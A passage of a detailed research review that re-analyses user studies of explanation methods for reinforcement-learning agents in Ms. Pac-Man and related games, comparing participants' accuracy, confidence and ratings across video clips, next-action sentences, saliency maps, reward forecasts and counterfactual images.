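The profiles differed just as clearly between algorithms in Ms. Pac-Man (R = 0.93). A viewer who had learned to recognise a dot-eating DQN agent from its map might therefore fail to recognise a dot-eating agent trained with another algorithm. Beylier and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man profiles could not yet help viewers identify dot-eating, because the method only covers objects chosen in advance, and their list of player, ghosts, lives, fruit and score leaves out dots and energy pills.

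## Stating the next action and showing what would change it

The Optimal Action Description (OAD), a sentence such as "move left", was the plainest explanation in the Ms. Pac-Man test. It states the agent's next action, which people have to guess from a saliency map. People shown OAD still identified the agent's goal only 28.7% of the time, too close to the guessing rate of 25% to establish that the sentence helped.

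Suppose Ms. Pac-Man is in a corridor. A row of dots with an energy pill at the end is to her left, and a ghost is approaching from her right.

| Agent's goal | Likely move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Eat Dots | Left | The dots are there |
| Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts | Left | The pill is there |
| Survive | Left | It leads away from the ghost |
| Lose a Life | Right | It leads to the ghost |

"Move left" rules out only the Lose a Life agent. If the ghost were blue, it might not rule out even that one.

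Towers checked how often this happened in the test. In nine of the 20 screens, agents with different goals had the same best action, and in five of those nine the agents were Eat Dots and Survive. But this overlap can't account for the low accuracy. If exactly two agents shared a move on each of the nine screens, someone who knew what all four agents would do would be right three-quarters of the time there and always right on the other 11:

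$$\frac{9 \times 0.75 + 11 \times 1}{20} \approx 89\%$$

Participants had no such knowledge, so they had to work out from a still image what each of four agents would do there before they could use the sentence to choose.

Some of the sentences also described moves that Ms. Pac-Man could not make. Three participants complained about this, and one mentioned an instruction to go up where there was a wall. That sentence may still have described the agent's chosen action accurately. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) note in *GANterfactual-RL* that the game ignores a move directly into a wall, so an agent can choose "up" in a horizontal corridor without changing course. Towers suggests warning participants that some actions may be impossible, but telling them which way Ms. Pac-Man will actually go would be more useful.

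### A preference for Survive

The table shows how often participants who saw OAD gave each answer, with correct answers in bold. The accuracies come from the published counts.

| Agent's true goal | Answered Eat Dots | Answered Energy Pills and Ghosts | Answered Survive | Answered Lose a Life | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat Dots | **25** | 12 | 41 | 24 | 24.5% |
| Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts | 32 | **18** | 30 | 18 | 18.4% |
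| Survive | 24 | 12 | **46** | 18 | 46.0% |
| Lose a Life | 30 | 17 | 27 | **26** | 26.0% |
| *Times people gave this answer* | *111* | *59* | *144* | *86* | |
| *Share of those answers that were right* | *23%* | *31%* | *32%* | *30%* | |

Towers and colleagues report an accuracy of 46.5% for Survive, far above that for the other three goals. But participants answered Survive 144 times out of 400, or 36% of the time. Someone who answered Survive that often without looking at the explanation would correctly identify about 36% of the Survive agents.

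The chi-squared test used earlier for the saliency maps can also check whether people's answers depended on the agent's goal. The published counts give a chi-squared value of 12.7 with 9 degrees of freedom. If the answers did not depend on the goal, a value at least that large would occur about one time in six (p ≈ 0.17). The answers as a whole are therefore compatible with people ignoring the sentence.

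Survive might be a partial exception. Participants answered "Survive" for 46% of the Survive agents and 33% of the others (p ≈ 0.02). However, this is the largest such difference among the four goals, and adjusting for that raises the p-value to about 0.06. OAD may have helped people recognise the Survive agent a little, but most of the 46% comes from how often they chose "Survive" whichever agent they saw.

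Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots rather than lose lives. The counts only partly support this. Participants answered Lose a Life 86 times with OAD, compared with 75 times with each of the other three explanations. With OAD, they instead avoided energy pills and ghosts, giving that answer 59 times, compared with at least 106 times with each of the others.

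The same people chose Survive only 97 to 107 times with the other explanations, so they did not favour it throughout the survey. Perhaps almost any move that doesn't end at a ghost looks like an attempt to survive, while a plan to eat a pill and then hunt ghosts takes more than one move to recognise. One participant thought a move into a dead end suggested self-destruction but could also mean the agent was hiding.

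### Whether it helped to think for longer

Towers and colleagues also used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare how long people took over right and wrong answers. The test finds the largest gap, at any response time, between the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers given within that time.

| Explanation | Right answers | Wrong answers | Largest gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
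| DSE (video) | 213 | 187 | 0.055 | 0.900 |
| TRD Summarisation (reward forecast) | 140 | 260 | 0.064 | 0.819 |
| OAD (next action) | 115 | 285 | 0.158 | 0.029 |
| SARFA (saliency map) | 91 | 309 | 0.086 | 0.632 |

Only OAD showed a significant difference in response time, with right answers taking longer than wrong ones. Towers and colleagues believe that people used the extra time to imagine how the action could serve each goal. That is plausible, since OAD gives people little choice but to do this.

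One such result among four tests is weak evidence, though. If time made no difference with any of the explanations, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.029)^4 \approx 11\%$$

The gap is also suspiciously large for an explanation that helped so little. If people either knew an answer or guessed, they would be expected to get 115 right by knowing 20 and guessing the other 380. Of those 115 right answers, 95 would be lucky guesses, which should take no longer than wrong ones. Even if people had taken longer on every question they knew than on any they guessed, the gap would be only about 0.17. The observed gap is nearly that large, so some of it is probably due to chance. Researchers could test the idea properly by making a random half of participants wait before answering.

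### What would make the agent turn around

Three of the agents in the corridor go left, but for different reasons, so different changes to the screen might send them right. Moving the energy pill to the right would attract the agent whose goal is to eat pills, if the ghost were not in the way. The Eat Dots agent would need dots there instead. A counterfactual explanation shows such a change. Unlike a saliency map, it can show whether an object attracts or repels the agent. If the agent goes left when the ghost is on the right and right when the ghost is on the left, it is avoiding the ghost.

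However, the smallest change may not be the most informative. Moving the ghost to the left could turn all three agents around, because all three avoid dying. A program that looked for the smallest change might then produce the same image for all three goals.

GANterfactual-RL generates such images with a neural network. Huber and colleagues treat the task like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra, where the animal must change and the background should not. Here, each category consists of all the screens on which the agent takes a particular action, such as going left or going right.

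To collect examples, the researchers let the agent play for 400,000 steps and label each screen with the action the agent chose. It moves at random a fifth of the time to reach a wider range of situations, but they discard the screens with random moves. They also remove duplicates and even out the number of examples per action.

They then train two networks together. The generator, *G*, receives a screen *s* and a target action *a′* and produces an altered screen. The discriminator, *D*, learns to tell real screens from altered ones and to predict which action the agent would take. Leaving out the averages over training examples, the generator learns to minimise

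$$L_G = L_{\text{real}} - \log D(a' \mid G(s,a')) + 10\,\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a) \rVert_1$$

The first term falls as the discriminator scores the altered screen as more realistic. The second falls as the discriminator assigns a higher probability to the agent taking the target action. The third measures how far the screen is from the original after the generator changes it back to suit the original action *a*. This discourages changes unrelated to the action.

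This training doesn't use the agent, because the discriminator's prediction stands in for its choice. The researchers therefore had to check afterwards whether the altered screens made the agents choose the target action. The success rates for their three Ms. Pac-Man agents were 59%, 49% and 46%, compared with 28%, 20% and 20% for an older method, Counterfactual State Explanations (CSE). A random choice among the agents' five actions would match the target 20% of the time.

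So roughly half of GANterfactual-RL's images were wrong about what the agent would do, possibly because they didn't show movement. The agents normally see the last four frames of the game, but the generator produces only one. The researchers fed the agent four copies of that frame, so nothing moved between them.

### Naming what an agent values

Huber and colleagues gave their three agents different rewards, so their user study comes close to a test of goal identification:

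| Agent | Reward | Average game score | Average steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-Ghost | The game's ordinary score, in which blue ghosts are worth most | 2,036 | 708 |
| Power Pill | Energy pills only | 1,488 | 696 |
| Fear-Ghost | +1 for each step survived | 944 | 6,490 |

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selected five screens from each agent's play, and participants saw each screen with the action the agent took. They then chose up to two objects that mattered most to the agent's strategy from a list of six: Pac-Man, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. They earned a point if they chose the object that the agent's reward emphasised, either alone or with Pac-Man.

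The control group saw only the screens and actions. The other two groups also had a slider under each screen that gradually turned it into a counterfactual image, made with either CSE or GANterfactual-RL.

| Group | Participants | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 |
| CSE | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

The GANterfactual-RL group scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.001) and the CSE group (p = 0.038). The control group in effect saw five OADs for each agent. Someone who picked one object at random, leaving out Pac-Man, would score 0.6 on average, so people learned little about what the agent valued even from five screens with their actions.

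The groups were not perfectly comparable. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each but excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group and none from the control group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals, which couldn't apply to the control group because it had none. The exclusions may have left the GANterfactual-RL group with more attentive participants, but they can't explain the whole difference, because the group's average would still have been 1.27 if all seven had scored 0.

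A larger limitation is that the question does not distinguish between seeking something and avoiding it. "Ghosts" was the right answer for the Fear-Ghost agent, but it would have been equally right for an agent trying to get caught. Counterfactual images could in principle show which goal an agent has, but this study did not test whether people can use them that way.

Participants also chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. Counterfactuals made no significant difference to these choices. Huber and colleagues point out that people often expect an agent that survives longer to score more. The Fear-Ghost agent survived about nine times as long as the Blue-Ghost agent but scored less than half as many points, so someone could identify both agents' goals correctly and still choose the wrong agent for scoring points.

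The people who learned more from the images were not more satisfied with them. On a five-point satisfaction scale, the control group averaged 3.77 after the first task and the CSE group 3.20, a significant difference (p = 0.004). The researchers had predicted that GANterfactual-RL would satisfy people more than no explanation, but the one-tailed test gave p = 0.996, which suggests it satisfied them less. Some participants in both counterfactual groups complained about visual artefacts in the images.

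### Alternatives the agent can reach

A generated image can show a situation that would take the agent a long time to reach, or that could never occur in the game. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the altered one. They score each sequence *A* by adding three penalties with adjustable weights:

$$L = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S$$

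*R* is the number of actions in the sequence, so a state that is quicker to reach gets a lower penalty. *F* is 1 minus the probability that the agent would follow that sequence. *S* is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose the desired action on arrival, which matters when the environment can change before the agent gets there. The program builds a tree of possible futures, discards states in which the agent would not take the desired action, and returns the remaining state with the lowest penalty.

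Gajcin and Dusparic tested this in a five-by-five grid where the agent has to shoot a dragon and trees or walls may block the way. All of RACCER's counterfactuals were possible under the rules and produced the desired action. For GANterfactual-RL, which was designed for images rather than small grids, 76% were possible and 58% produced the desired action. But RACCER found a counterfactual in only 75% of cases, mostly because a well-trained agent would never take the action in question.

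In a user study, 63 people saw RACCER's counterfactuals and 58 saw GANterfactual-RL's. Participants studied ten states with explanations for an agent, then predicted its actions in ten new states without explanations. The RACCER group was right 76.19% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 70.94% (p = 0.0185). There was no group without counterfactuals, so the study can't show how much either method helped.

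Gajcin and Dusparic also asked about the agents' priorities. One agent went around walls to keep costs down, while the other chopped through them to finish sooner. Participants had to say which agent they would choose to save money and which to save time. RACCER's group was right 53.17% of the time and GANterfactual-RL's 58.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the groups was not significant, and neither score is reliably above guessing. Participants could predict about three in four moves but could hardly tell which agent saved money and which saved time. The two agents differed most clearly at walls, so participants could predict many of their moves without noticing the difference.

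Reachability matters less to someone trying to identify an agent's goal than to someone who wants advice on how to get a different result, because the first person only needs to see what the agent responds to. An image with the ghost on the other side of Ms. Pac-Man could be informative even if the ghost would take 30 steps to get there.

Changing the agent's action instead of the screen also keeps the alternative realistic. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) force a driving agent to take its second-best action, let it continue as usual for a few more steps, and show the result alongside what it really did. In the corridor, the viewer would see Ms. Pac-Man eating dots on one path and meeting the ghost on the other. As with the "contrastive highlights" described earlier, people ranked the agents' priorities best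 when they saw these comparisons together with reward bars.

### Newer tests of counterfactuals

More recent studies have shifted towards finding out why an agent failed. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, trained a model to work backwards from a desired outcome to the situation in which the agent would have taken the right action. Their agent had to make coffee in a Minecraft-like game after the researchers moved, blocked or removed something.

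All 70 participants watched the agent fail and saw four snapshots of its attempt. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with an image of what the agent had expected to see. Participants then picked the cause of the failure from 16 combinations of an object and what had happened to it. Singh and colleagues report that the images significantly improved people's understanding. But participants knew from the start that the agent was supposed to make coffee.

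*CausalXRL* (2026) uses cause-and-effect graphs to explain agents in a strategy game. Participants who could consult a graph for the current situation answered more multiple-choice questions correctly, and people said the graphs were useful for understanding the agent's strategy. But one participant had trouble with the loops in a graph until the experimenter explained them. Neither study shows that people could name an agent's reward function. Both studies also used games. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers had so far applied counterfactuals for reinforcement-learning agents only in environments like grid worlds and Atari games.

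Counterfactual images could be a fifth explanation in the four-goal test, but it would be hard to produce enough of them. Each screen would need a working image for each of the four agents, because otherwise people could identify the goal from the screen alone. If each image had a 50% chance of working, independently of the others, only one screen in 16 would have all four at the first attempt.

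## Confidence and ratings compared with accuracy

Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. Comparing these ratings with accuracy shows whether people could tell when they had identified an agent's goal and when they were guessing. A developer would need to know this before acting on an explanation.

### Confidence in individual answers

The table shows how many answers were right at each level of confidence, calculated from the accuracies and totals that Towers and colleagues report. The last row combines the answers for all four explanations.

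| Explanation | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE (video) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 10 of 32 (31%) | 45 of 92 (49%) | 119 of 213 (56%) | 35 of 58 (60%) |
| TRD Summarisation (reward forecast) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 72 (31%) | 43 of 132 (33%) | 55 of 149 (37%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| OAD (next action) | 5 of 9 (56%) | 12 of 42 (29%) | 37 of 129 (29%) | 51 of 172 (30%) | 10 of 48 (21%) |
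| SARFA (saliency map) | 3 of 14 (21%) | 14 of 83 (17%) | 29 of 115 (25%) | 34 of 143 (24%) | 11 of 45 (24%) |
| *All four* | *21 of 44 (48%)* | *58 of 229 (25%)* | *154 of 468 (33%)* | *259 of 677 (38%)* | *67 of 182 (37%)* |

Participants marked 859 of their 1,600 answers "confident" or "very confident". They were right on 38% of these and 31% of the rest. About half of that gap arises only because people were confident more often with the videos, which were also the most useful explanation. Looking at each explanation separately removes this effect:

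| Explanation | Answers marked confident or very confident | Accuracy of those answers | Accuracy of the other answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | 271 | 57% | 46% | +11 |
| TRD Summarisation | 180 | 37% | 34% | +3 |
| OAD | 220 | 28% | 30% | −2 |
| SARFA | 188 | 24% | 22% | +2 |

Confidence somewhat predicted accuracy with the videos, but the evidence is modest, since the 11-point difference is about two standard errors (p ≈ 0.04, treating the answers as independent). With the other three explanations, confidence barely predicted accuracy, and the small differences could easily be due to chance.

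Some cells in the first table contain too few answers to interpret. The highest accuracy, 80%, comes from people who were very unconfident about a video, but only four of five answers were right, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. Across all four explanations, people were right more often when very unconfident than when very confident. But they gave only 44 very unconfident answers, which could all have come from as few as four people.

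The paper describes clearer trends than the table supports. Accuracy with OAD stays between 28.6% and 29.7% across the three middle confidence levels, which contain 343 of the 400 answers, although the paper describes it as falling with each step up in confidence. The paper also calls the unconfident answers about saliency maps significantly less accurate (17.5%) than the others, but a standard test on the published counts gives p ≈ 0.16.

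### How overconfident people were

Towers and colleagues conclude that people were often highly overconfident. That depends on what participants meant by "confident", since the word doesn't specify a probability. On a lenient reading, confident answers should be right more often than wrong, and only those about videos were. A third of all the answers in the survey (533 of 1,600) were both confident and wrong.

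For OAD and SARFA, the lack of a link between confidence and accuracy is limited evidence of poor self-knowledge. People who guessed every answer would be right about 25% of the time at every level of confidence, even if they knew they were guessing. The stronger evidence is that so few people recognised they were guessing. They marked 55% of their answers with OAD and 47% with SARFA as confident or very confident.

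The videos are a better test because people did learn something from them. If people either knew an answer or guessed, getting 213 of 400 right would mean they knew about 151 answers and guessed the other 249. If they could also tell which answers they knew, they would have been confident about only those 151, all of them correct, and 25% accurate on the rest. In fact, they were confident about 271 answers and 46% accurate on the rest. This model is crude because people often have partial knowledge, but the comparison suggests they were often sure of guesses and unsure of answers they had good reason to give.

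Towers and colleagues also write that the explanations "caused users to overestimate" their ability. The study can't establish this, because participants never rated their confidence without an explanation. They might have been just as confident after seeing only the game screen. They also had little chance to correct themselves, and one participant wrote that "it was difficult to be confident without feedback".

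Confidence can also be compared with accuracy across participants instead of across answers. Towers averaged each participant's confidence over all 16 questions and found a correlation of 0.159 with their accuracy. Confidence therefore accounts for only 2.5% of the variation in accuracy, and with 100 participants, the correlation is compatible with no link (p ≈ 0.11).

A high correlation between confidence and accuracy was unlikely in any case, because 16 questions measure a person's ability poorly. If everyone had been equally good at the task, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 1.85 answers, and the scores of 100 people would typically have ranged from about 1 to 10. The actual scores ranged from 1 to 9, so there may have been few differences in ability for people's confidence to reflect.

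### Ratings of each explanation

For each explanation as a whole, participants rated their confidence, how easy it was to identify the goal, and how well the explanation helped them understand it. The table shows the average ratings out of 5.

| Explanation | Confidence | Ease | Understanding | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 | 53.0% |
| OAD | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 | 28.7% |
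| SARFA | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 | 22.5% |
| TRD Summarisation | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 | 34.9% |

The explanations rank in the same order on all three ratings, with DSE first, then OAD, SARFA and TRD Summarisation. By accuracy, TRD Summarisation ranks second instead of last, and the other three keep their order. People were clearly more accurate with TRD Summarisation's reward forecasts than with SARFA's saliency maps, but it is less certain that they were more accurate than with OAD.

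People's low ratings of the forecasts were reasonable, since they gave the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time with them. The more serious mistake was to rate OAD so highly. Of the 100 participants, 59 said they had mostly or completely understood the agent's strategy from the videos, and 59 said the same of OAD. People who said this of the videos were right 55% of the time with them, while people who said it of OAD were right only 30% of the time with it.

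A sentence such as "move left" is easy to understand, and people may have mistaken understanding the sentence for understanding the agent. One participant called OAD "the easiest", and another found it a bit easier "as I knew the intentions", although OAD's sentences gave only the agent's next move.

An average rating could be misleading even if the people who gave high ratings did well. The thesis's appendix has the data to check whether they did. In each cell below, the first figure is the accuracy of people who gave a favourable rating (4 or 5), and the second is everyone else's.

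| Explanation | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | 59% / 47% | 59% / 48% | 55% / 51% |
| TRD Summarisation | 37% / 34% | 32% / 36% | 32% / 37% |
| OAD | 34% / 25% | 29% / 29% | 30% / 27% |
| SARFA | 24% / 22% | 23% / 23% | 24% / 22% |

With DSE, people who gave favourable ratings did better on all three questions. With TRD Summarisation, people who found the forecasts easy or felt they understood them did slightly worse than everyone else, though the differences could be due to chance. With OAD, the confidence ratings show a 9-point difference that did not appear in the answer-by-answer ratings. Because the table contains 12 comparisons, one such difference is weak evidence of a real link.

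### Twenty-six students who preferred videos

The earlier survey in which Towers first used DSE collected only opinions. Twenty-six volunteer university students rated three kinds of video and two kinds of saliency map. The videos were DSE, the Skill Explanation (the version that shows one whole skill), and a Plan Explanation, which added a written description of the skill. One saliency map used Grad-CAM and the other used perturbation.

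Students rated how much they agreed with four statements about each explanation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements covered whether the student understood how the agent worked, whether the explanation was detailed enough, whether it was satisfying, and whether the student could predict the agent's next action from it. The average ratings were 4.0 for the Plan Explanation, 3.5 for DSE, 3.3 for the Skill Explanation and 2.5 for each of the saliency maps.

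The students then compared explanations in pairs, and on average 83.3% preferred the video to the saliency map. The percentages for individual pairs are all multiples of one-sixth, such as 17%, 67% and 83%, which 26 people answering the same question could not have produced. Each comparison may therefore rest on only about six answers. Even a unanimous preference among six people would be compatible with a true rate as low as 54%.

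The survey could show that these students liked the videos more than the saliency maps, but not that they understood the agents better. Nobody checked even the statement about predicting the next action, though it would have been easy to ask the students for a prediction.

The content of the explanation students liked best is also open to doubt. The Plan Explanation depended on a program that sorted the agent's play into skills. Towers checked this program in Breakout by measuring how closely the actions in different stretches of play matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs of stretches both labelled skill 0 averaged 0.60, while pairs with one stretch of skill 0 and one of skill 1 averaged 0.64. Readers could therefore learn little from the label "skill 0" about what the agent was doing. Students may have valued the written description without being able to tell whether the category behind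 it made sense.

Towers acknowledges that the survey measured only preference and presents the goal-identification test as the remedy. The later results support the students' preference to some extent, since people did much better with DSE than with another type of saliency map. According to the thesis's abstract, people preferred its explanations of the agent's future in both surveys, but this is wrong for TRD Summarisation, which had the lowest ratings of the four.

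### Opinion and performance in other studies

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation and a condition with no explanation. The 286 participants answered 14 common-sense questions about imaginary people, with suggestions from a virtual agent that was wrong on five questions. Each participant saw one kind of explanation throughout, then rated it on a 30-item questionnaire.

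Counterfactual explanations had the highest average rating, 177 points, and tables of answer probabilities had the lowest, 145. The group without explanations averaged 158. The probability tables scored significantly lower than every other kind of explanation, and counterfactuals scored significantly higher than no explanation. But accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

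In Silva and colleagues' study, the correlation between individuals' ratings of the explanations and their accuracy was 0.15, almost the same as the 0.159 between confidence and accuracy in the Ms. Pac-Man test. The correlation was weak even though participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question, which may have led some to rate the explanations highly because they knew they were doing well. Ratings correlated much more strongly with trust in the agent (0.56).

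Silva and colleagues conclude that explainability significantly improves performance, but a weak correlation can't show this when the group without explanations did about as well as the others. Their study is also only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because the researchers wrote the explanations by hand and participants could answer from common sense without understanding the agent. With about 36 people per group, the study could also have missed modest differences in accuracy.

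A more recent experiment may explain why confidence was informative for the videos and not for the rest. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs of data over time. Highlighting was meant to show which part of each graph the AI had used, and the researchers varied how much of the highlighting was in the right place, from 100% down to 55%.

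| Highlighting in the right place | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | People who agreed they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

When the highlighting was fully correct, people's ratings correlated with their accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, including one with 85% correct highlighting, most of the correlations were close to zero. Even in the fully correct group, the link appeared mainly among people who predicted well. These were exploratory analyses of about 50 people per group, so the exact values are uncertain, but the pattern fits the Ms. Pac-Man results. Ratings were somewhat related to accuracy when the explanation gave people useful information, but a large minority still believed they understood when it didn't.

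Towers and colleagues argue that their findings "converge" with two earlier studies of agents with different rewards, in which people also did poorly despite high confidence. The earlier studies support only part of this. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, people who saw reward bars identified Pac-Man agents' priorities better than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos, but satisfaction was nearly the same in both groups, between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7. The counterfactual images tested by Huber and colleagues also improved understanding without improving satisfaction. Both studies show that better explanations don't always get higher satisfaction ratings. But these ratings can't show that people were overconfident, because a person can be satisfied with an explanation and still doubt their answer.

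The same mismatch appears outside reinforcement learning. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found only a weak correlation between satisfaction and test performance when an agent taught people about Social Security. People reported being satisfied even with "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but give no useful information.

### Uses for self-reports

Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reported questions "cannot determine effectiveness". Their results support this if it means that ratings can't replace a test. A researcher who had collected only ratings would have ranked OAD above the reward forecasts and believed that OAD helped people understand an agent nearly as well as video did.

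Ratings may contain some information about effectiveness. DSE came first on all three ratings, so a developer who chose an explanation by its ratings would have chosen the most effective one. But this is only one success, and a random ranking of the four explanations would put DSE first a quarter of the time. The link between confidence and accuracy with the videos is also modest evidence in favour of self-reports.

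Gyevnar and Towers recommend measuring performance first but still asking for opinions, partly because opinions may indicate whether people will adopt an explanation. Developers may never open a chart they find unreadable, even if an expert could learn a lot from it. The low ratings for TRD Summarisation are useful because they identify a problem with its presentation, which accuracy alone would not have distinguished from a lack of information.

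They also argue that people's beliefs should match an explanation's performance, because someone with a strong but incorrect belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who had no explanation. By that standard, confident mistakes matter more than hesitant ones. Participants made 159 confident mistakes with OAD, 143 with SARFA, 117 with DSE and 114 with TRD Summarisation. TRD Summarisation had the fewest mainly because participants were less confident when reading its forecasts.

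Future studies could measure confidence better by asking people for the probability that their answer is right. With four options, someone who knows they are guessing should answer 25%. Researchers could then compare the stated probabilities with the share of answers that were right, without having to decide what "confident" means.

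## What the comparison can and cannot separate

People identified the Ms. Pac-Man agents' goals more often with DSE's video clips than with the other three explanations. In the thesis's abstract, Towers attributes this to the content, since explanations of the agent's future did better than the baselines. But the concluding chapter recommends video as a medium because it did better than images and text. Either the content or the medium could be the reason, because the study didn't test any medium with both kinds of content.

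### Content and medium

| Medium | Describes the agent's future | Concerns only the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Video | DSE, 53.0% | Not tested |
| Chart and text | TRD Summarisation, 34.9% | Not tested |
| Text | Not tested | OAD, 28.7% |
| Still image | Not tested | SARFA, 22.5% |

At least two accounts fit these numbers equally well. The two explanations of the next action average about 26%. Information about the future may add 9 points to that in any medium, with video adding another 18. Or it may add 27 points in any medium that people can read, and TRD Summarisation fell 18 points short of that because people couldn't read its charts. A written description of the agent's next few seconds of play, which nobody tested, would score about 35% on the first account and 53% on the second.

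DSE also differs from the other explanations by showing many screens instead of one, and what the agent did instead of what it expected or responded to. The explanations may also differ in accuracy. A DSE clip can come from a poorly matched situation, but it at least records real play. The reward forecasts presumably came from retrained copies of the agents, and a saliency map depends on how the program hides parts of the screen.

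Inaccurate explanations can make people's answers less accurate. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people's accuracy fell by about 15 points when only 70% of the highlighting was in the right place. Their task was different, but the drop is close to the 18-point gap between DSE and TRD Summarisation. Towers and colleagues did not measure how accurate their four explanations were.

Presentation is another possible cause. Rachum and colleagues plan to give a language model each explanation method as a bundle of papers, code and instructions, and they warn that the resulting score will reflect both the method and its packaging. In the survey, the size of DSE's videos and the wording of the introductions could also have affected the results. Researchers also tend to know best how to present their own methods, and SARFA was the only one of the four developed outside the project. But participants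 gave their lowest ratings to TRD Summarisation, which Towers had developed, so there is no sign of strong favouritism.

### The screen alone and an ordinary clip

The study lacked the no-explanation group that Gyevnar and Towers had recommended. People who saw only the game screen would have scored about 25%, but their answers would have helped to interpret the other results. For example, participants favoured Survive when they read OAD's sentences, and a screen-only group would have shown whether the screens alone suggested that answer.

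A control for confidence could go further and offer an explanation with no useful content. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) did this in a study that taught people chess tactics. One group received no explanations of the recommended moves. Another received "placebic" explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which learners already knew because the program had recommended the move. A third received useful explanations, such as that a pawn was attacking the king and rook at once. The equivalent of a placebic explanation in Ms. Pac-Man would be "The agent chose the move it values most", which is true of all four agents. If people felt as confident with that sentence as with OAD, little of their confidence would come from the information in OAD.

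A more serious gap is that the comparison did not include ordinary gameplay clips, so it cannot show how much DSE's similarity search helps. If random clips of the same agent also gave 53%, the search would add nothing, and the main finding would be that people can often recognise an agent's goal by watching it play. If they gave 40%, the search would add 13 percentage points.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) used a similar control in a study of language models. It asked 20 people to choose which of four objectives best described the trend in a set of four responses. An algorithm selected the responses for half of the 400 judgments, and the other half used random ones. The same split between selected and random examples would work for clips of Ms. Pac-Man.

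### Agents that may not pursue their reward

An answer counted as correct if it named the reward function used in training. But participants could only see evidence of what the agent had learned, which may not match that reward function. If the Eat Dots agent had learned to flee from ghosts and eat whatever lay on the way, a participant who answered Survive would have described its behavior well but been marked wrong.

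Towers and colleagues acknowledge that the agents sometimes played poorly but don't report their scores. A simple check would be to let each agent play many games and score every game under all four reward functions. The Eat Dots agent should collect more dots than the other three, and the Survive agent should live longest. If an agent isn't the best of the four at its own goal, its training reward is a poor standard for judging whether people identified its goal correctly.

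The test may also have made the agents look less purposeful than they are. Because all four agents had to act on the same 20 screens, three-quarters of the screens shown for each agent came from other agents' games, and may have put it in situations it rarely met in training. Rachum and colleagues describe a failure called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in unfamiliar conditions stays competent but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

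The published answers should allow a partial check of whether unfamiliar situations caused some of the errors. For each explanation, about 100 of the 400 answers concern an agent on a screen from its own play, and about 300 concern an agent on a screen from another agent's play. Much higher accuracy on the agents' own screens would suggest that they did. Towers and colleagues do not report this comparison.

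Imperfect agents also lower the highest score that anyone could achieve. Suppose that in a fifth of the clips the agent's behaviour fits one of the wrong goals better than the right one. A perfect observer would then score about 80%. Participants' 53% would cover about half of the distance from guessing to the best possible score:

$$\frac{53 - 25}{80 - 25} \approx 51\%$$

With a ceiling of 100%, it covers only 37%.

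An expert's results would help to estimate that ceiling. One table in the thesis is captioned as giving accuracies for the 100 participants "and an expert user", but it has no column for the expert, so an expert's accuracy with any of the four explanations is unknown. If an expert did well with the reward forecasts, the participants' low scores would point to a problem with presentation or training. If the expert also failed, the forecasts might not contain enough information.

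### A list that contains the answer

Choosing from four goals is easier than naming one unaided, and accuracy depends on which goals are on the list. The goals were of two general types, eating things and living or dying, and with the videos participants chose a goal of the right type 78% of the time. If the list had included only one goal of each type, accuracy might therefore have been about 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. If it had included several kinds of eating, accuracy would probably have been lower than 53%.

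Because participants choose from a list of goals, the test also can't show whether they would notice a goal they did not expect. Lose a Life is a strange goal, but participants read it among the options before every answer. A developer looking for a fault has no such list. The faults Rachum and colleagues plan to study include one that few people would think to list as a goal, in which a traffic-light agent switches the lights back and forth, raising the number of cars that pass per second while the queues grow.

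Some evidence suggests that people can spot an unlisted fault. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Olson and colleagues of a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. After seeing counterfactual images, 90% of non-experts identified the flaw, up from 57% before. However, the flaw was in what the agent could see, not in its goal.

Researchers could test whether people recognise an unexpected goal by adding a fifth agent and the answer "none of these". The fifth agent might be rewarded for staying in the left half of the maze. A useful explanation would lead people to choose "none of these" often for that agent and rarely for the other four. Researchers could also ask people to describe the goal before seeing the list. Their descriptions would be harder to mark, but would show what people think of unprompted.

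### Who took part and how carefully they answered

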